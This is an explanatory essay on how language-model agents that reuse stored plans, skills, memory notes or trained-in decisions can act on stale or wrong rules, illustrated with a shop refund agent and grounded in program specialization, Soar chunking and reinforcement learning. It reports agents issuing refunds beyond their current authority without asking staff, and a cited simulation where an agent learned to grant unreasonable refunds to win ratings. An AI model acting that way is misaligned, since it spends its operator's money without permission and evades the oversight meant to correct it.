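# Safety risks when AI agents reuse decisions they once reasoned through

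## What it means for an agent to reuse a decision

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and a set of tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, and lets the model choose how to use them at each step. The model can deliberate at each step, which means working out its action from the current facts, rules and goals. Many agents now skip deliberation where they can and act on the result of earlier reasoning instead. A result reused in this way is a stored decision. It can be a plan, a file of instructions, a note about a past task or a tendency trained into the model itself. Reusing decisions saves time and money, but it becomes a safety problem when a stored decision is wrong for the current case and the agent doesn't notice because it has stopped reasoning about it.

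Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write the choice of an action as a draw from a probability distribution:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, $\mathcal{I}$ is its fixed instructions, $o_t$ is what it observes, $m_t$ is what it has retrieved from memory outside the model, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Language models are stateless, meaning they keep nothing between calls. Anything the agent worked out earlier can therefore affect its current action only as text in the prompt or as a change to $\theta$.

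An agent that starts from nothing on each task spends a lot of time and money, most of it on planning. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) studied agents in which a planner model reasons about what to do next, an actor model does it and reports back, and the planner reasons again. Without reuse, planning took 1,813 of the 1,959 seconds the agents needed for 100 questions about company finances. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill, for eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. An average coding task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single round of reasoning and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Input accounts for more of the bill than output because the agent carries its whole history forward and the model rereads it in every round.

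Spending more doesn't reliably improve the work, either. When Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on every problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and accuracy levelled off at moderate cost. A developer who stores a good plan therefore gains some predictability as well as savings, which were about half the cost in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Suppose a shop runs a support agent, and a customer wants $35 back for a cracked lamp. The agent reads the refund policy, checks the order, finds that only refunds of $50 or more need staff approval, and pays. It then stores a rule to approve refunds under $50 without asking staff. For months the rule is right, and each small refund takes one lookup instead of several rounds of reading and reasoning.

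Then the shop lowers the limit to $20. Somebody updates the policy document, but the agent no longer opens it. The next request for $35 matches the rule, the payment system accepts the transfer, and the customer is pleased. No error appears, and the agent keeps approving. The rule contains the earlier conclusion without the reason for it, so changing the policy doesn't change the rule. Because the rule includes the words "without asking", the agent also doesn't consult the one person who might have caught the mistake.

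### Where the decision lives

How hard the shop will find it to put this right depends on where the agent kept the rule.

One way to reuse a decision is with a plan cache, which stores plan templates from finished tasks and matches them to new requests. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a small model first reduces the request to a keyword, so that a request to average the numbers in a document becomes "mean calculation". The system then searches the cache for that exact keyword. If it finds a match, a small planner (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, in the main experiments) fills in the template with the details of the new case. Otherwise, a large planner (GPT-4o) writes a new plan. If the run with the new plan succeeds, fixed rules cut the lengthy reasoning out of the log, another small model removes names and numbers, and the system saves the result as a new template.

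If that last filter removes the $50, the small planner has to find the limit again in its current input, and may well find the new one. If the filter leaves the number in the plan, the old limit stays too. A match also saves computation by using the small planner instead of the large one, but the large planner is probably more likely to detect that a plan no longer fits.

The templates are text, so the engineers who run the service can read, correct or delete them, though customers would normally never see them. When the cache is full, it automatically deletes entries, starting with the one that has gone unused longest. This rule makes sense for speed, but it means a stale plan that many customers trigger is among the last to be deleted.

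A skill library is a more deliberate way to reuse decisions. A skill is a reusable procedure, written as instructions or code, that an agent retrieves from the library when a task seems to need it. The idea in its present form goes back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 played the game Minecraft by writing programs. It ran each program, then revised it using the game's feedback and the error messages. If a second instance of GPT-4 judged that the program had done its task, the system saved it in the library under an embedding of its description (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together). For each new task, the system fetched the five closest programs, and GPT-4 could combine them into larger ones. This works well in Minecraft because the recipes stay fixed, so a program that has once made a stone shovel can keep making them. A company's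 refund limit can change, and a saved procedure that relies on the old limit would then be wrong.

By 2026 the common form of a skill was a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, a format that originated with Anthropic, according to specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery*. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a name and a description, of at most 1,024 characters, of what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions in ordinary prose follow, and the folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Agents load all this in stages:

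- At startup, the name and description of every skill, roughly 100 tokens each.
- When the agent decides that a skill applies, the full instructions.
- Scripts and reference documents only as the task requires them.

So the agent decides whether a skill fits before reading it. An optional, experimental field lists pre-approved tools that the skill may use. A refund skill for the shop could therefore contain both the $50 rule and standing permission to use the payment tool. The format has no field for an expiry date or for the facts the instructions depend on. A skill's author could put either in the free-form metadata, but the format doesn't require agents to act on it.

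Anyone with access to the folder can read, edit or delete a skill. *They Are Not Static*, Li's survey of skill libraries, rates SKILL.md packages, program code and short written lessons as open to human inspection and editable without retraining. A manager who suspects the refund skill is wrong can search it for "50" and fix it in a minute, but it is harder to notice that the skill may be wrong in the first place.

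Retrieved experience is a still looser form of reuse, in which the system places records of past tasks, or lessons drawn from them, in the agent's prompt. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents that browse the web. After each task, an evaluator model judges whether the agent succeeded. If it did, a model extracts the routine and replaces specific details with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes a slot for any product name. Each step of the routine records the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons instead of routines, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of content. The lessons come from both successes and failures, which a model tells apart without correct answers to check against. For a new task, the agent retrieves the most similar items and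 adds them to its instructions. The system adds new lessons to the old ones, and its basic loop has no step for removing any.

People can read these notes as easily as a skill file, but the agent writes them, often with nobody watching. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps both instruction files that the user writes and notes that Claude writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. Both load at the start of every conversation, and Claude treats both as context but is not guaranteed to follow them. A user who needs to block an action has to install a hook, a check that runs before the tool does. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, that the content of a deleted record can survive in other records derived from it. If the shop erases the note about small refunds, a later note on "fast resolution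 of complaints" may still contain its substance.

The last place to store a decision is the model's weights. Internalization means training a model to give directly an answer that it used to reach through many steps. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) traces the idea back to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which stored the results of a slow search over possible moves in its parameters. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system for agents that starts training with skill files in the prompt. At intervals, the system tests the model on matching tasks with and without each file and keeps only the files that still help, within a limit that shrinks steadily to zero. By the end, the model works without any skill text. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes an even more compact case, in which a model reasons through a question and then learns to give the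 same verdict in its first answer token, before any reasoning. The method needs no labelled answers because it trains the model on its own conclusions, but this means the model can also internalize wrong ones.

Nobody can find the refund rule by reading the model's weights. Li puts SKILL0 among the skills that people can examine only by watching the model's behavior and can edit only by further training. Deleting the original skill file changes nothing, and the model sometimes acts as though the file were still there. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, found that after a common form of this training, 12.2 to 46.0% of test runs referred to the missing skill. A shop that rents its model from a developer usually can't retrain it, but it can write the new $20 limit into the prompt and test whether the model follows that limit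 instead of the old rule.

### How it goes wrong

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, distinguish error propagation, in which an agent copies mistakes from its stored records, from misaligned experience replay, in which it follows outdated or irrelevant records. Better matching of records to requests helps with irrelevant records but not with outdated ones, because the new request looks exactly like the requests for which the outdated record used to be right.

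The support agent might have misread the policy on day one, missing a clause that applied the $50 limit only to faulty goods. If it reasoned through each case afresh, it might get the next one right, but a stored mistake recurs with every customer who matches the rule. The check on what gets stored is often a model's own judgment, and a bad decision can look like a success. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that kept its experiences. Somewhere between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds bring good ratings, and its behavior on a set of test requests, steady until then, abruptly became unsafe. Without any attacker involved, the agent had acquired its own aim of collecting ratings, at the expense of the business it worked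 for. Removing the original record may not be enough, since *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes faulty rules that reappear when an agent draws new rules from tasks that the old ones guided.

An agent can also reuse a sound decision on a case it doesn't fit. Suppose the policy treats gift cards like cash and sends every gift card refund to a manager. A $45 gift card refund still sounds like any other small refund, and keywords, descriptions and embeddings all match requests by what they sound like. Zhang and colleagues chose exact keywords partly for this reason, and accuracy fell when they let similar keywords count as matches. But even an exact match on "refund request" would cover the gift card. In a higher-stakes example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of items such as names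 and phone numbers, and later reused it on medical data. The tool ran without error but left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

A reused decision can also be stale, meaning that it was right when made but is wrong now. The world, the rules or the goal may have changed. *MAGNET* (2026), a system for agents that operate apps, deals with "workflow drift", the mismatch that arises when an app update changes the steps of a task. Such drift often shows quickly, because the agent looks for a button that is no longer there. A change in the rules is harder to notice, because the shop's payment system will send $35 as readily after the limit drops as before. A change of goal may be even harder to notice. If the shop used to pay small claims freely to win customers and now wants above all to stop fraud, the old rule still runs without error but serves an aim the shop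 has given up. Psychologists studying animals and people call an action a habit when it continues after its outcome has lost its value, and stale decisions are close enough to habits for the comparison to be useful.

It is hard for an agent to tell when its stored knowledge is out of date. Luo and colleagues observe that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign and can still rank as highly relevant in a search by meaning. Ding and colleagues add that if nothing marks a months-old summary as expired, it can override fresh evidence merely because it scores higher in retrieval.

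Ding and colleagues note that when an agent forgets everything between tasks, checking its safety only requires checking that the current prompt is free of tampering and that the agent has permission for the tools it uses. Those checks are not enough when an agent stores decisions, because a stored decision can itself authorize actions. Whenever the support agent issues a refund between $20 and $50, it spends money it no longer has permission to spend, while its own records show it following a rule. The sums are trivial, but the same mechanism would let a stored credential open a system long after its owner meant the access to end. Organizations also tend to tighten a limit because something has gone wrong, so an agent that follows the old rule bypasses a correction just when people have decided they need it.

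## Theory from computer science: specializing a decision to fixed assumptions

Computer scientists had a precise account of stored decisions decades before language-model agents existed. It comes from partial evaluation, a technique that speeds up a general program by running part of it ahead of time. Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993), in *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation*, start with a program $p$ that takes two inputs. Call them $s$, for static, and $d$, for dynamic. Ordinarily the computer waits for both and works out $p(s,d)$. If $s$ arrives early, a partial evaluator can do all the work that depends only on $s$ and write out what remains as a new program, $p_s$, which needs only $d$:

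$$p_s(d) = p(s,d) \quad \text{for every } d$$

This residual program, as Jones and colleagues call it, is often much faster than the original. Much of the gain can come from removing interpretation, the process of rereading instructions each time they are carried out. *Partial Evaluation*, a page of notes from the University of Texas, gives the rule of thumb that an interpreted program takes ten times as long as a compiled one. An agent that rereads the refund policy for every customer is interpreting in much the same sense.

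The equation guarantees the right answer for every $d$, but only for the $s$ that went into it.

### The refund rule as a residual program

In the shop example, $s$ is the refund limit in the policy, $d$ is the amount a customer asks for, and $p$ is the deliberation that ends in paying or asking staff. With the limit at $50, the residual program is:

$$p_{50}(d) = \begin{cases} \text{approve} & \text{if } d < 50 \\ \text{ask staff} & \text{if } d \geq 50 \end{cases}$$

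When the limit falls to $20, the right program becomes $p_{20}$. The two programs agree below $20, where both approve, and from $50 upwards, where both ask staff. They disagree in between. If requests range evenly from $0 to $100, the stale rule wrongly approves this share of them:

$$\frac{50-20}{100} = 30\%$$

The stale rule approves half of all requests, so 60% of its approvals are now wrong. The average wrong approval is $35, which adds up to $10,500 of unauthorized spending per 1,000 requests. Real requests won't be so evenly spread. The error rate is the share of requests that fall between the new limit and the old one, so a shop that mostly sells $30 lamps would have a much higher error rate than one that sells sofas.

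The harm also depends on whether the limit rises or falls. If it had risen from $50 to $80, the stale rule would also be wrong about 30% of requests, but it would send those customers to staff unnecessarily. That would waste time, but the agent wouldn't spend money without permission.

The policy is no longer an input to $p_{50}$, so $p_{50}(35)$ is "approve" whatever the current policy is. Running the rule more carefully can't reveal the fault, and neither can rerunning the tests it passed when it was new. Something outside the rule has to compare it with the current policy or respond to the consequences of using it.

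A programmer who uses partial evaluation chooses which inputs to hold fixed, but the support agent held three things fixed without choosing to: the limit, the kinds of goods the limit covered, and the shop's wish to settle small claims quickly. All three belong in $s$, though nobody wrote them down.

### Learning a rule from one explained example

*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes a general machine learning method that lets a program specialize its own knowledge as it works. The program starts with a definition of the concept it is to learn, one example of that concept, and a domain theory, which is a set of rules and facts about the subject. It is also given a criterion for which terms the finished rule may contain, so that the rule takes little computation to apply. The program first proves from the domain theory that the example fits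 the definition. It then works back through the proof to find the conditions under which the same proof would succeed for other cases.

One of their examples is learning when it is safe to stack one object on another. The definition counts a stack as safe if the lower object isn't fragile or if the upper one is lighter. The example is a red box, with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, on a blue end table. The program multiplies volume by density to get the box's weight, 0.1. Nobody has weighed the table, but the domain theory has a default weight of 5 for end tables. The box is lighter, so the stack is safe, and the program learns this rule:

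$$\text{volume}(x) \times \text{density}(x) < 5 \ \text{ and } \ y \text{ is an end table} \ \Rightarrow \ x \text{ is safe to stack on } y$$

The rule omits the colors because the proof didn't use them. It keeps the default weight only as the number 5, just as the refund policy was kept only as the number 50. If somebody later corrects the default to 3, the rule will still allow a box weighing 4 on an end table. The domain theory can also calculate a table's weight from its volume and density, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this result may contradict the default. The learned rule assumes 5 for every end table, whatever the calculation gives.

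The program could have stored its stacking rule without fixing the table's weight. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, a review of Steven Minton's book of that name, asks whether the rule should fix the weight in advance or work it out at the time of use. He sees little evidence that it is always best to specialize as far as possible. The shop's agent could likewise store "approve refunds under the current limit" and look up the limit each time, which still saves most of the reasoning. That rule would still be correct after the limit dropped to $20, but not after the policy gained a new clause about gift cards.

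Mitchell and colleagues also correct earlier work that generalized an explanation simply by replacing its specific values with variables. That method works for some concepts but not for stacking, where the program has to combine volume and density and keep the 5 as a constant. The plan caches and web-browsing agents in the previous section do something similar when they strip names and numbers from a successful run. In the refund case, the $35 should become a variable and the $50 should either stay a constant or become a lookup, but only the reasoning shows how to treat each number.

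#### Is this the same as partial evaluation?

The stacking rule follows entirely from the domain theory, so in principle a program could derive it without an example of a box on a table. Mitchell and colleagues concede this but defend examples as a way to direct effort, since a program that derived every possible description of a cup would spend most of its time on cups that nobody will ever make. Van Harmelen and Bundy argued in 1988 that explanation-based learning is equivalent to partial evaluation, and that the example only determines which part of the theory to specialize. Zito-Wolf agrees and thinks researchers have given the result too little attention.

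The methods still differ in practice. Clark and Holte (1992) note in *Lazy Partial Evaluation* that partial evaluation can need vast amounts of memory. Explanation-based generalization is biased toward reusing proofs it already has in usable form, so it may settle on a poor one.

If the equivalence holds, a learned rule is as good as the domain theory behind it for as long as that theory stays the same. Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990), in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, reply that the equivalence fails when the system doesn't believe everything in its domain theory beforehand. Suppose a system believes that dolphins are fish, and is told that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. It can explain this by combining "dolphins are mammals" with "mammals are warm-blooded", although it didn't believe the first statement. It could have built the same explanation without hearing about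 Fred, but would have had little reason to accept it. Partial evaluation of such a theory would produce rules that deserve little belief. The example gives the system grounds to believe one of them, so it adds knowledge as well as directing the system's effort.

Rosenbloom and Aasman's system has no degrees of belief. It builds its explanation in a workspace where it treats nothing as true, then stores the resulting rule in one where it treats everything as true. They therefore require a domain theory that generates only plausible explanations. But a plausible explanation can be false. For example, Fred's warm blood would equally support the idea that all large sea animals are warm-blooded, which would be wrong about most sharks.

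Language-model agents are closer to the dolphin case than to the stacking case. A model can find a plausible explanation for almost any outcome, and after a success it can adopt that explanation as a rule. The customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation did this when it concluded that refunds bring good ratings.

### How Soar builds a chunk

Soar is a long-running system for building agents out of if-then rules, and it can store decisions automatically. It calls each stored rule a chunk. Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of its manual, describes the process in detail:

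1. The agent's rules fail to settle what to do next. Soar opens a subgoal, a separate workspace in which further rules can work on the problem.
2. As each rule fires there, Soar records the facts it matched, along with the variables and limits in the rule itself.
3. When a rule in the subgoal passes a result up to the main workspace, Soar starts building a chunk at once.
4. Soar traces back from the result through the rules that produced it. If one of them tested a fact in the main workspace, that test becomes a condition of the chunk. If it tested a fact that existed only in the subgoal, Soar looks further back for the source of that fact.
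5. Soar works out which values can vary. A value stays fixed if the reasoning required exactly that value. Other values become variables, within whatever limits the original rules set.
6. Soar adds the chunk to the agent's rules. The next time its conditions hold, the agent gets the result in a single step.

A chunk can replace hundreds of rule firings. Better analysis in step 5 also lets fewer chunks cover more cases. For example, an arithmetic agent that learned 1,263 rules in version 9.4 learns 8 in version 9.6.

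Step 4 determines what happens when the refund limit changes. If the limit is in the main workspace, the chunk compares the request with it every time. Once the limit drops to $20, a $35 request no longer matches, and the agent has to deliberate again. If the agent instead recalled the policy from long-term memory inside the subgoal, the chunk has no condition that tests the policy.

The manual defines a chunk as correct if, with the chunk switched off, the agent would go through the same reasoning as before and reach exactly the same result. A chunk is over-general if it can fire in situations where the original reasoning would never have taken place. The definition suggests testing any stored decision by disabling it for a sample of cases and letting the agent work them out from current information. In the refund example, where the stale rule is wrong 30% of the time, the chance that a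 sample of ten random requests would not reveal the fault is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%.

According to the manual, a chunk can come out wrong or too general under these conditions:

- The agent used preferences to choose between options, and the chunk leaves out the reasons for those preferences. Soar includes them only if the developer turns on a setting.
- The agent chose an option at random or by numerical scores, so the same situation could produce a different result next time. Soar detects this and refuses to store the chunk.
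- The reasoning depended on something being absent from the subgoal, such as a fraud warning. Soar can't work out what would guarantee its absence in future, so it leaves that condition out.
- The result depended on the agent having tried every option. No fact in the main workspace represents this, so a later chunk that builds on the result can lack the reason for it.
- Several facts supported one intermediate conclusion. The original reasoning drew a single result from it, but the chunk fires once for each fact. A lamp that arrived both cracked and late might then earn two refunds.
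- The reasoning used knowledge from long-term memory. That knowledge may change later, and Soar has no access to the reason why one memory came up and not another. If the recall happened inside the subgoal, the chunk also omits the recalled knowledge from its conditions.

A chunk that is too narrow does less harm, because it fails to match and the agent goes back to deliberating.

Developers sometimes want the omission described in the last item of the list. A chunk that worked only while the instructions were present would be of little use to an agent that learns from instructions. The manual therefore suggests putting the instructions in long-term memory and recalling them inside the subgoal, so that the chunk does not depend on them. It warns that this makes over-general chunks very easy to create, and advises developers to make the rules also test the corresponding facts in the main workspace.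 In the shop example, the agent could then act without the policy's wording but would still have to check the limit.

Chunking is off by default. Version 9.6 has an optional filter for the problem of absent facts, but it would block all learning in some agents because nearly all their reasoning relies on something being absent. Requiring strict correctness can therefore remove the benefit of storing decisions.

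Soar can run a chunk it has learned but can't read it, which makes corrections difficult. In an example from Rosenbloom and Aasman, the system learned from one case that a "good" object might be wheeled and square, then encountered a good object that was tracked and elliptical. It couldn't edit the first chunk, so it learned four more, each of which rejected one outdated part of what the first recalled. From then on, all five chunks fired together. The outdated content remained in the system, and the right answer depended on the corrections firing every time.

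### When stored rules cost more than they save

Even a correct rule may not be worth keeping. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, pointed out that a system has to keep testing whether its learned rules apply, and that these tests can cost more than the rules save. This became known as the utility problem. In simple form, the average value of a rule per decision is:

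$$U = fS - M$$

Here $f$ is the share of decisions to which the rule applies, $S$ is the effort it saves each time, and $M$ is the average effort needed to test whether it applies. A rule that saves 40 seconds but applies to one decision in 100 saves an average of 0.4 seconds per decision. If the test takes 0.5 seconds, the system would be faster without the rule.

Minton's PRODIGY system measured how much time each rule added and saved, and discarded rules that slowed it down overall. According to Zito-Wolf, it typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated and ran two to three times faster as a result, close to the speed-up from hand-written rules. Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with each other. A plan cache that saves only successful runs would miss this kind of lesson. However, Zito-Wolf cites later work that attributes the prevalence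 of such rules to the particular problems PRODIGY solved.

*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* divides the utility problem into two cases. A single rule may take a great deal of computation to match, or many rules that each take little may add up. The second case applies directly to skill libraries. If each skill's name and description take roughly 100 tokens, an agent with 500 skills would load 50,000 tokens before starting its task.

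Utility in this sense measures speed, on the assumption that the rule is correct. That was reasonable for PRODIGY, which derived its rules from a domain theory that its designers assumed to be complete and correct. The stale refund rule would score very well because it is quick to match, applies often and saves several rounds of reasoning. Checking whether its assumptions still hold would lower its score. An agent tuned only for speed would therefore tend to lose the checks that make its stored decisions safe.

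### Guards and records of reasons

Compilers deal with the same problem. In JavaScript, the plus sign can add numbers or join text, so the general code has to check which operation applies. If a function has so far received only whole numbers, the compiler can produce a fast version that handles nothing else, preceded by a guard that quickly checks that the inputs are whole numbers. When text arrives, the guard fails and the program returns to the slow, general code, which gives the right answer. Programmers call this return deoptimization.

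A guard makes the stored decision depend on $s$ again. If $s_0$ is the policy at the time the agent stored its rule, the guarded version is:

$$g(s,d) = \begin{cases} p_{s_0}(d) & \text{if } s = s_0 \\ p(s,d) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This equals $p(s,d)$ for every $s$ and every $d$, so it stays correct when the policy changes. It is still fast as long as comparing $s$ with $s_0$ takes much less work than reasoning through $s$.

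Such a check would easily pay for itself at the shop. After the limit falls, 60% of the stale rule's approvals are wrong, and the wrong ones average $35, so the average cost per approval is $21 in unauthorized refunds. If the shop counts that money as lost and a check costs one cent, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the limit has fallen is above about 1 in 2,100.

Deciding what the guard should check is harder. If it compares the whole policy document, correcting a spelling mistake will make the check fail, and the agent will deliberate again unnecessarily. Comparing only the limit avoids this but misses the new clause about gift cards. Neither guard will detect that the shop no longer wants to settle small claims quickly, unless somebody has recorded that aim as one of the assumptions.

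Some compilers avoid checking an assumption every time the code that depends on it runs. A Java system may compile a fast version of a program on the assumption that a certain operation has only one implementation. It records the assumption and discards the fast code if the program later loads a second implementation. This takes almost no computation between changes, but it works only because every new implementation has to pass through the system that keeps the record. A shop could do the same if every policy change went through a system that recorded which rules depended on the policy.

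Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, apply this kind of record-keeping to reasoning in general. When a program infers $C$ from $A$, $B$ and the rule that $A$ and $B$ together imply $C$, the system records all three as the justification for $C$. If the program later withdraws $A$, the system withdraws $C$ too, unless $C$ has another justification that still holds. The system can trace justifications back to find every assumption a conclusion depends on. If two conclusions contradict each other, it can do the same to find an assumption to give up.

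Doyle's system also allowed a conclusion to depend on the absence of a belief. It could conclude that an end table weighs 5 as long as it had no other information about the weight, and drop that conclusion when somebody weighed the table. If the support agent recorded justifications for its notes, it could withdraw its $50 rule when the policy changed, along with any later note on "fast resolution of complaints" that depended on the rule. But a truth maintenance system doesn't observe the world, so somebody would still have to enter the new policy. The system can also trace only the reasons that the program reported.

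Soar uses a similar analysis to build temporary rules. When learning is off, it still builds one for each result, but removes the rule as soon as its conditions stop holding, whereas a chunk stays in memory whether or not its conditions hold.

### What carries over to language-model agents

A residual program is equivalent to the original by construction, but a language-model agent has no such guarantee that a skill file gives the same results as the reasoning behind it. Its evidence is usually one or a few successful runs, which test a few values of $d$ under a single $s$. The refund rule could therefore be wrong for some customers even if the policy never changed. Mitchell and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a complete domain theory for most real tasks, and a support agent's knowledge of its customers and employer is incomplete.

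Language models also usually pick words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different reasoning on different runs. Soar does not store a chunk in a similar case. Comparing a skill with fresh deliberation is still useful, but it takes repeated runs to tell a faulty skill from ordinary variation.

An agent that reads its stored decisions as text has one advantage over a residual program. The program $p_{50}$ can't respond to a new policy because its only input is the amount. A model that reads the $50 rule also reads the rest of its prompt, so if the new limit is there, it may notice the conflict and follow the new limit. It can't do this if the policy isn't in the prompt, or if the skill runs as a script that takes only the amount. Training the rule into the model's weights may also make the model less likely to notice the conflict and follow the new limit, even when the policy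 is in the prompt.

A more basic obstacle is that the stored rule rarely records what the decision depended on. While the agent was deliberating, its prompt contained the policy, the order, the shop's instructions and the descriptions of its tools, and any of these may have affected the decision. Without a record of which ones did, a developer doesn't know which facts to guard, and a truth maintenance system has no justification to withdraw. Asking the model for its reasons afterwards may not solve this, because it can give a plausible explanation that leaves out something the decision depended on.

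## Theory from reinforcement learning: stored values, planning and when to think again

An agent with no record of its reasons can still learn from what happens when it acts. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, describes two ways to do this. A model-free agent stores one number for each action in each situation, which estimates the reward the action will eventually bring. It normally picks the action with the highest number. A model-based agent stores what it has learned about how the world responds to its actions, and uses this to work out the consequences when it has to choose. "Model" here means a model of the world, not necessarily a language model.

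*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) calls the model-free method caching. It calls the model-based method tree search, because that method explores a branching set of possible futures. A cached value takes almost no computation to use, but it is a single number with no link to the particular outcomes behind it. Tree search takes time and memory and is prone to error when the tree is deep, but it responds quickly when an outcome gains or loses value. Daw and colleagues identify caching with habit and tree search with goal-directed action, in which an animal or person acts to get an expected outcome and stops when that outcome loses its value.

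In the simplest case, a model-free agent updates its stored value $Q$ after each try:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far one result moves the stored value. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, the agent's usual action has a stored value of 10, and the only alternative is worth 4. If the reward for the usual action then drops to 0, its stored value falls to 9 after one try and 8.1 after two. After eight tries it is 4.3, and only after the ninth does it fall below the alternative, to 3.9. By then the agent has missed nine chances at a reward of 4. A planner that knows of the change compares 0 with 4 and switches at once.

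With a learning rate of 0.5, the agent would need only two tries instead of nine, but a single unlucky result would halve the stored value of a good action. An agent that instead averages all its results equally adapts more slowly as it gains experience. After 100 tries worth 10 each, it would need 151 worthless ones before the average fell below 4.

Delayed rewards slow the correction further. When a task takes several steps, a model-free agent updates each action toward the stored value of the next one, so a drop in reward lowers the values of earlier actions only after it has lowered the values of later ones. If the action in the example came one step earlier, the agent would need 20 tries instead of nine.

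All this assumes that the agent receives negative feedback. Without any feedback, the stored value stays at 10. The problem is worse if the shop's support agent learns from customer ratings. Customers are as pleased with a $35 refund after the limit drops as they were before, so $r$ stays high and every unauthorized payment reinforces the stored value.

### Habits without values

On this account, enough bad outcomes will eventually break a habit. Some psychologists doubt this. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out in a book chapter that in both early and more recent accounts, habits form through repetition, whether or not the action brought a reward. Such habits may store no values at all. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) describes a paper by Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig that develops this view. Shenhav told the newspaper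 that if habits are value-free, learning that an outcome has lost its value isn't enough to change them, and the person has to relearn the behavior itself.

A simple way to write this is to give each action a habit strength $H$, which moves toward 1 when the agent takes the action and toward 0 when it takes a different one:

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha\,(1 - H) \quad \text{or} \quad H \leftarrow H + \alpha\,(0 - H)$$

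The reward doesn't appear in either formula, so the nine worthless tries in the earlier example would have strengthened the habit. With the same learning rate of 0.1, an agent with a habit at full strength would have to take the alternative seven times before the new habit became stronger than the old one. Something other than habit would have to cause those seven choices.

*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* offers some support from a task with a 600-millisecond limit on responses. Computational models in which habit strength varied with repetition did better than models without that assumption. This is evidence that repetition matters, but it doesn't rule out a role for reward.

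Zhang and colleagues' plan cache works by repetition too, since frequent use protects a template from deletion whatever its results.

Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, put habits of this kind into a language-model agent that controls a virtual person. The agent retrieves a habit when something in its surroundings matches the habit's cue. A planner proposes other actions, predicts the consequences of each, including the habit, and scores how well they serve the current goal. The agent then takes the action with the highest total:

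$$U = w_G\,Q + w_H\,H$$

Both $Q$, now the planner's score, and $H$ run from 0 to 1, and the weights $w_G$ and $w_H$ add up to 1. Stress, fatigue and mental load shift weight from the planner to the habit. Suppose a habit has strength 0.9 but a planned value of only 0.1, and the alternative has a planned value of 0.8 and no habit behind it. With a weight of 0.7 on planning, the alternative wins by 0.56 to 0.34. If stress halves that weight to 0.35, the habit wins by 0.62 to 0.28, even though its planned value is still only 0.1. Bao and colleagues wanted a realistic virtual person, and this behavior is realistic. But an agent with access to a payment system could, in the same way, recognize that a decision is stale and still carry it out.

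### Storing predictions instead of values

An agent can also store something between a bare value and a full model of the world. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to be in each future state. To see how it works, let $r$ be the list of rewards in all states and $T$ the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another, given how the agent normally behaves. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The values of all states are then:

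$$V = r + \gamma T r + \gamma^2 T^2 r + \cdots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \cdots)\,r = M r$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $r$ unchanged. $M$ contains the predicted visits and no rewards. *Reward Bases* notes that if the rewards change, the agent gets correct values immediately by multiplying the same $M$ by the new $r$.

Suppose the support agent has stored a prediction that 90% of small refunds satisfy the customer and 10% go to fraudulent claims. A satisfied customer is worth 10 to the shop, a fraudulent claim costs it 10, and asking staff is worth 4. Paying is then worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$, so the agent pays. If the shop decides that fraud is six times as bad, paying is worth $9 - 6 = 3$, and the agent immediately starts asking staff. But suppose the cost of fraud stays at 10 and more people learn that the agent pays small claims, until 35% of claims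 are fraudulent. The true value of paying also falls to $6.5 - 3.5 = 3$, but the agent still predicts 10% fraud, so it calculates a value of 8 and keeps paying.

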